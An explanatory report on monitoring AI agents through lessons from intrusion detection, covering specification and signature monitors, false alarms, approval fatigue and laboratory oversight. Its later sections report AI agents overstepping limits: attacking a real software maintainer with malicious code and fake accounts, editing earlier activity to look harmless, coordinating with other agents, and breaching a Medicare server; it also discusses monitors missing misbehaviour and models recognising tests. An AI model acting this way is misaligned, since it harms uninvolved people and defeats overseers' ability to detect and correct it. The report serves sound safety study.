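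Since the second check can't recover anything the first has missed, the first should be broad. Claude Code's auto mode follows this pattern. Its fast first stage has a likelihood ratio of about 11, and the two stages together reach 208, so the slower stage improves the odds that an alarm is true about 19 times. The improvement cost some detection on real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, as reported earlier. The full system did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, missing 5.7 percent, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*

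### Two checks inside one system

Ko and colleagues (2000), in *Specification-based Techniques*, put both specification checks and signature checks into wrappers, which are pieces of code that intercept a program's requests to the operating system. One system could therefore apply both kinds of check to the same requests.

Part of their specification for `imapd`, a mail server, shows how the response can differ from rule to rule:

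| Request by the mail server | When the wrapper reports a violation | Does it stop the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file for reading | The file isn't readable by everyone, doesn't belong to the user, and isn't one the program created | No |
| Change a file's permissions | The program didn't create the file | No |
| Start another program | Always | Yes, with an error code |

A wrapper can also read the data in a request, which ordinary logs usually left out. Ko and colleagues wrote one for `passwd`, the program Unix users run to change their passwords. When a user runs it, the wrapper checks that it changes only that user's password in the password file. An attacker who took control of `passwd` and altered a user's identity number would trigger an alarm, whatever flaw they had exploited.

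Auto mode's two checks also respond differently. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, a probe scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to the text instead of blocking it. The monitor for tool calls can block them. Adding a warning suits a signature monitor that often flags ordinary documents as attacks, since an unnecessary warning does much less harm than a missing document.

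### Statistics on top of a specification

Sekar and colleagues combined a specification of a network gateway with learned statistics. The specification divides the traffic into short histories but raises no alarms itself. Instead, the statistics determine when those histories have become unusual.

When a packet arrives from the internet for a machine inside the organisation, the monitor opens a history in the state "packet received". The history ends normally if the gateway passes the packet on within 60 seconds, and in a timeout if it doesn't.

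During training, the monitor counts how often histories take each path. It keeps separate counts for the whole network, each sender, each receiver and each sender-receiver pair, over periods from a thousandth of a second to a thousand seconds. It sorts the counts into ranges that grow geometrically, and later raises an alarm if a count falls more than one range above the highest in training. For example, if each range were twice as wide as the last and the highest training count were 5 (in the range 4 to 7), the alarm would start at 16.

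The monitor has no rule for address sweeps, the scans described earlier in which many packets go to unused addresses. But each of those packets ends in a timeout, so the sender's timeout count jumps. The specification includes timeouts only because gateways sometimes fail to deliver a packet.

On the 1999 DARPA recordings, the monitor detected all 43 of the probes and denial-of-service attacks within its scope and raised an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. The 43 included 13 port scans, some of which had only three packets, each from a different machine.

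For this result, Sekar and colleagues left out attacks that need only one malformed packet, because one packet can't produce an unusual frequency. They also left out attacks that appeared only in recordings from inside the network, and a few where the surrounding recordings were damaged. Their system merged alarms less than a few minutes apart, so 5.5 is a count of incidents rather than suspicious packets.

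The same method could help detect the agent that copies a customer database through permitted lookups. A specification could divide the agent's work into histories that each begin with a lookup and end with or without an action on that customer's account. Copying the database would produce a burst of lookups with no action, which could be detected even if nobody had thought to limit lookups. An agent that only answers customers' questions would also produce many such histories in its normal work, so the statistics would have to come from agents with similar jobs.

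### What a false alarm costs

The best combination depends on what happens after an alarm.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect if the run is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Record it in a log | Some storage | No protection now, but evidence for later |
| Block the call and explain why | A retry, or a failed job | Prevents that call |
| Pause and ask the user | The user's attention, and idle time until the user answers | Prevents the harm if the user recognises it |
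| Send it to a human reviewer | Minutes of a specialist's time | Limits further damage, unless the agent waits for the review |

When responding to an alarm is disruptive, a company may have to make its monitor less sensitive. Sekar and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their method on email viruses in a network with 400 simulated email users. Their detector could respond only by shutting down the mail server or many users' machines, so they tuned it to raise an alarm only after the other defences, many of them signature-based, had failed and the virus was out of control.

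In hundreds of test runs with about ten types of virus, the other defences failed seven times. The detector caught the virus in all seven, after 2.2 to 36.4 minutes, and raised no false alarms. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of the method's accuracy, because the long delay would have suppressed most of them. If the response had only been to hold back suspicious messages, a faster and less accurate detector could have been good enough.

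If a human reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the 20,000 alarms from the illustrative specification monitor would occupy about 209 people working eight-hour days. With correlated errors, both monitors agree on 555 alarms, which would occupy about six people.

The company could send those 555 alarms to reviewers and automatically block the suspicious call in the other 20,000 or so flagged runs. These runs would include only 30 of the harmful ones, but probably most of the novel attacks, since the signature monitor would rarely detect those. Blocking would keep the specification's main advantage without anyone having to read its alarms, though it would still interrupt about 2 percent of harmless runs.

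Reviewers couldn't easily find the 30 harmful runs by sampling, because a random sample of 100 of those 20,000 runs would have only about a one in seven chance of including even one. Grouping the alarms by rule and by cause would be a better use of their time, because it would also reveal faulty rules.

### How people respond to frequent alarms

One compromise is to ask the user, who knows whether the new supplier is real, but nearly all the alarms would be false. With the illustrative specification monitor, a user who starts ten runs a day would get a false alarm about every five days and a true one about every three and a half years.

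Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people who have to approve an agent's actions all day stop paying close attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too.

A test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through programming sessions in which one permission prompt was for a dangerous command. The website Hyrax reported that the testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

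The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue seems to be only part of the explanation, since even testers who had seen few prompts caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what the command would do, in which case asking less often would not help much. Paid testers may also take less care than people working on their own code.

If users did as badly with the illustrative specification monitor's alarms, asking them would stop about 11 of the 80 harmful runs it detects. An alarm that appears every five days and explains what is suspicious should get more attention than a routine prompt, but the test didn't measure that.

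People do seem to read some requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests that they engage more with a question about the whole job than with one about a single command. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger, since a user may reject a plan simply because another approach would be better.

OpenAI also moved from monitoring single actions to monitoring whole sessions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that work alone for hours or days. The monitor reviews everything the agent has done and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the record and let the agent continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and later tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions.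 When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity.

Automatic blocking did far better than the testers, but the testers were clicking through prompts. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when high-stakes infrastructure is involved.

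### Waiting for more evidence

A company can also wait for more evidence before responding. Suppose one user account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and each run from an account triggers the specification monitor independently at the rates given above. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an intruder by a factor of 40.

| Alarms on consecutive runs | Probability that the account belongs to an intruder |
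|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 86% |

A simple count of alarms isn't enough, though. An honest user with ten runs a day would collect three false alarms in about 15 days, so the time between alarms matters too. A script that triggers the same false alarm on every run would also quickly make an honest account look guilty.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the base-rate problem by deriving the optimal time to wait before acting on a signal. Because the exact solution is hard to apply, the paper also derives a short-sighted version that is easier to compute. In simulations, this simpler version did better than two approaches common in practice, one based on Bayes' theorem and the other on a fixed number of alarms.

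Waiting for more evidence makes sense when an intruder keeps using the same account, because later behaviour provides that evidence and the damage may build up slowly, but not for a single payment to a thief, which may be the only harmful call in the run. A monitor can handle both cases by blocking a suspicious call at once and waiting only before it involves a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similar design, in which the user eventually gets a permission prompt if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions.

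### How laboratories review their own agents

AI companies use agents for much of their internal work, and the systems that monitor these agents also raise more alarms than people can read. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which separate AI models review transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers decide whether it is concerning and how to respond.

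OpenAI described a system with more stages in October 2026:

1. Probes that read a model's internal activations
2. A reviewer based on a language model
3. An investigative agent
4. An automated investigation
5. A response by people

The purpose is to let responders step in before an incident escalates. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitoring.

A company might want four automated stages because together they could remove most false alarms even if no single stage were very accurate. To use invented numbers, if each stage removed 90 percent of the false alarms that reached it and kept 90 percent of the harmful runs, the illustrative company's reviewers would receive about 66 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. This calculation assumes that the stages make independent errors, but four stages that rely on similar language models may well share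 some.

In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic separates monitoring after the event, which includes automated offline monitoring, from measures that can stop an action. Those measures include sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and AI-assisted review of code changes. In another 2026 report, Anthropic adds less formal sources, such as what employees notice during ordinary use and reports from outside users.

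The share of traffic that a monitor reads limits how much it can detect. A perfect monitor that read a random tenth of all runs would still miss 90 percent of the harmful ones. Anthropic has two offline monitors that read its internal traffic at various sampling rates, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reads all of one part of that traffic, the output from models that reasoned at length while working in common agent software.

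Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet illustrates the volumes involved. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, for closer review, according to The Next Web. At five minutes each, one person would have needed almost 370 working years to review them. Anthropic instead used its own models and tools for examining their internal workings. One of the four confirmed incidents happened in January but was discovered only in August, so the stored transcripts were useful long after it was too late to block the action.

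AI reviewers produce false alarms too. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. The models caught about 98 percent of it but raised three false alarms for every two real catches, a precision of 40 percent. False alarms would make up a larger share of the total if cheating were rarer.

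Even a confirmed incident can take a lot of work to understand. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated a hack by a group of OpenAI's agents that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million pieces of files from a message board they had set up. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read most of this material, or about $300 per transcript.

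## What changes when the agent itself is the source of the misbehaviour?

The Unix programs that Ko monitored did little harm until somebody misused them. An agent can do harm with no outsider involved, so the lessons of intrusion detection apply to agents only where its assumptions still hold. Those assumptions are that people can list what a program is meant to do, that harm is visible in the program's actions, that new attacks resemble old ones, and that the program doesn't reason about the monitor. We can check these assumptions against two incidents from mid-2026.

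### Two incidents without an outside attacker

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well AI agents could hack by having them break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

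In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) calls this a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people install. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

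The other incident took place in Australia on 19 June. Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the public models was researching public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got the server to execute its commands by sending them through the public interface for requesting reports, which required no account or password.

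OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that it has no indication the agent accessed personal details. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September.

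### Can anyone list what the agent should do?

Ko could list the intended behaviour of a privileged program because such a program was meant to do very little. These two jobs allowed a much wider range of behaviour. An agent can succeed at a hacking exercise by a route that the exercise's designers haven't described, and a research question can lead it to almost any website. It may still be possible to list some actions that no such job requires.

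The rules in this table come from analysis done after the incidents, which made them easier to write. No published study has run them on either trace.

| Rule | Who would apply it | Would the incident have broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may contact only listed websites. | AISI | Probably, because the agent also sent people messages and files through a file-transfer service, but the code submission would pass if the list included GitHub |
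| Outside the exercise network, the agent may download files but may not open accounts, post or send messages. | AISI | Yes, at the latest with the first fake account |
| The agent may contact only listed websites. | OpenAI | Probably not, since the portal publishes data on the agent's topic |
| The agent may read only what a website offers to the public. | OpenAI | Yes, if the monitor can recognise a request that goes further |
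| The reporting service may produce reports, but may not list the server's files or create any others. | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Yes |

A list of permitted websites is the obvious specification, but it is weak in both cases because the most serious actions took place at sites the agents could legitimately visit. An agent that needs programming tools has good reason to visit GitHub, where many are kept, as does an agent studying medical spending to visit a Medicare portal. The list might have caught the AISI agent using the file-transfer service, but it would have allowed the malicious submission.

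The download-only rule would have caught the attack on the software project without any knowledge of supply-chain attacks or a check on whether the code was malicious or the maintainer was real. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, so the rule follows from the purpose of the permission, much as Ko's rules did.

Someone could have written this rule beforehand. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It left access open in this one partly because a capable human attacker would have the whole internet, and it did not anticipate that agents would target real people. It says it was too slow to revisit a judgement made for earlier models. So it was harder to see a reason to accept the rule's drawbacks than to think of the rule. For example, the rule would cause a false alarm at each site that requires an account for downloads.

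For the Medicare portal, almost anyone would have written OpenAI's plain-English rule against taking anything that isn't public, but turning that rule into a check is much harder. The harmful request went through the same interface as ordinary requests for statistics, so a monitor would have to distinguish them by meaning. A language model could be used for this, but one false alarm per million runs would add up to thousands over billions of runs.

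The agent's failed attempt at the health institute might have been easier to notice. A rule that a research agent must stop and ask after a site denies it access could have raised an alarm before the agent reached Medicare. But the rule would also interrupt legitimate research whenever a page required a subscription.

The rule for the reporting service is the most conventional of the five. It resembles the finger daemon's specification, and someone could write it without knowing about the flaw or thinking about AI. A service normally has to read its own program files and settings, so a monitor could hardly flag the agent for doing so. But the agent also obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It is not public whether Services Australia had such a monitor. In the Information Age timeline, the agency's first warning is OpenAI's email, which staff noticed almost 36 hours after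 it arrived.

The same run can therefore need two different monitors. For OpenAI, the agent was its own software going beyond its assigned task, while for Services Australia it was an outsider attacking a public server, which is the situation intrusion detection was built for.

### Did a signature exist?

Attackers have long made public services carry out their instructions. The 1988 worm did this to finger daemons, so a broad signature for such attacks might have matched the request to the Medicare portal. A signature for the particular flaw is less likely to have existed, because Services Australia's specialists did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email.

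In the AISI test, signatures existed but were of little use for this job. AISI had switched off the hacking filters, which are classifiers trained to recognise cyberattacks. Left on, they might well have blocked the attack on the maintainer, but they would also have interfered with the exercise, because the exercise itself consisted of hacking. The permitted and forbidden attacks differed mainly in their target, which a signature for an attack method does not cover.

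Anthropic retrospectively tested several monitors on three similar incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two. The PyPI case might have given AISI a useful signature, but Anthropic announced it on 30 July, two days after AISI discovered its own incident.

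The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring alerted AISI on 28 July when it flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that people commonly use to disguise where traffic comes from. This alert was closer to a signature than to a specification of the exercise, and it responded to a by-product of the attack. It still allowed AISI to stop every run within an hour.

Both incidents resembled past attacks by people more than past misbehaviour by AI. Fake identities, malicious code submissions and planted instructions all had established names before July. But AISI says it had never observed an agent aiming social engineering at real people, so anyone writing a signature for that behaviour would have had to draw on past human attacks rather than earlier agent incidents.

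Models also repeat the same behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
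| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Such repetition helps signature-based monitoring, because a signature written from one run may match many later runs by the same model. But the steep fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 suggests that a signature fitted to one model's behaviour could go out of date with the next release. The download-only rule would apply to all eight models.

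### Does the harm show in the actions?

In both incidents, the traces showed what the agent did, including the fake accounts, the submitted code and the instructions to the server. The agent's actions could not establish whether the maintainer was a real person, and the agent's own account of this was wrong. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and stated that they were part of the exercise.

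A monitor that relies on such statements can make the same mistake. Anthropic also ran new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the PyPI incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic tested them on cases it already knew about.

A model's reasoning does not always mention harm, even when the model attacks. In replays of the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring in general. These findings favour specifications that refer to actions and their targets, since neither depends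 on how the agent explains itself.

It favours them only when the forbidden action looks different from the permitted one. If the agent had been a programmer's assistant with permission to submit code to that project, an honest submission and a malicious one would be the same call with different text, and the download-only rule would be useless. In the actual incident, a human reviewer recognised the code as malicious.

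### When the program reasons about the monitor

An AI agent may adapt its behaviour when it is monitored, unlike a program such as a finger daemon, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Intrusion detection has long had to deal with human intruders who adapt, which is why the DARPA evaluators disguised attacks.

Most of the evidence concerns the related but separate issue of models recognising tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises. Newer Claude models considered this far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because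 in 89 percent of its runs it stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

This matters for monitors because their detection rates also come from tests. If a model misbehaves differently, or less, when it recognises a test, then a monitor's detection rate on staged misbehaviour poorly predicts its detection rate on real misbehaviour. False alarm rates are less affected, because a company can measure them on ordinary work.

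An agent's behaviour can also depend on who it thinks is watching. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In the AISI incident, the agent revised its earlier activity after a public challenge. A monitor therefore needs a record that the agent can't edit, and it shouldn't base its verdict on the agent's answers. However, Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the four incidents it investigated. The evidence so far doesn't show that agents in general plan around their monitors, but it is enough to make it unsafe to keep assuming that they don't.

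### How far does the comparison with an insider go?

These agents most resemble Anderson's authorised user who abuses their access. AISI now warns of agents in privileged settings that act beyond their authorised scope. Such an agent already has tools and permissions, so it may do harm without breaking into its operator's systems. In that case, a signature for break-ins has nothing to match, and a specification has to cover how the agent uses its access.

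The comparison with a dishonest employee is weaker on motive. Such an employee usually wants something the job doesn't offer, such as money, and investigators can look for that motive. AISI concluded that its agent acted to solve the exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. Because the harmful steps were part of the work, they are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones. An agent pursuing its assigned task may also accept a legitimate route to the same goal when blocked, as the agents in the FORGE tests did when they asked for approval.

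Employers also rely on deterrence, but an agent can't lose its job or go to prison. Australia's government has accepted recommendations aimed at deterring the developer instead. According to Information Age, they include considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Such an offence would make a written specification more valuable, since a company could use the specification as evidence of the steps it took.

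Identical agents can take up each other's schemes, which rarely happens with employees because they don't have identical colleagues. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. A monitor that judges each run separately would not use evidence from earlier runs to assess these agents, and a calculation that treats runs as independent would be wrong here.

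An operator monitoring an AI agent has two advantages over an employer monitoring staff. It can record every tool call, while few employers could record their staff's actions so completely or would want to. It can also stop a run just before the harmful act, change one fact and see what the agent does next, which is impossible with an employee.

### When nobody said what was permitted

AISI had not told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It says such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to wrongly believe that the exercise could not be solved within its intended scope. Someone might argue that the agents broke no instruction and that AISI was at fault.

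Unclear instructions seem to explain much of one of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The task description didn't define which systems were in scope, and the model assumed that the company's were. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

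They explain less of what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. Long-running agents work from summaries of their earlier steps, and the researchers edited the model's summary before letting it continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four of them, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in each of 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

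Three in 25 is a rough figure, compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 30 percent, and an operator would normally put such an order in the instructions rather than in a summary. Still, a clear prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than any amount of evidence from which it could have inferred one. This is a reason to state the scope outright, and to have a monitor enforce it, because the prohibition alone did not always work.

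How an operator states the scope also matters. One of the invalid reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated, though a rare one, was that the exercise's list of forbidden targets didn't include him or anyone like him. Like a signature, a list of forbidden targets covers only what someone thought to include, and no such list could name every uninvolved person. A list of permitted targets puts everyone it doesn't name off limits by default.

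Most everyday instructions come with neither kind of list. Suppose a user tells the banking agent to "sort out the overdue bills", and it pays them all, although the user wanted only a summary. The trace is complete and every payee is known, but the user and the agent still disagree about what the instruction allowed. Brömme recommends the verdict "unknown" when information is missing from the log, whereas here the user never decided whether the instruction allowed payment.

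Such cases also affect how a monitor's precision is measured. A monitor might raise 20 alarms: 5 for clear violations, 5 that are clearly mistakes, and 10 for runs with an ambiguous instruction. Its precision is 75 percent if the labellers side with the operator on the ambiguous runs, and 25 percent if they side with the agent.

Auto mode resolves the ambiguity in advance by treating anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. That default would cause many pointless interruptions if it applied to reading files or drafting text. It makes more sense for actions that affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer, because the operator had no authority to permit those actions.
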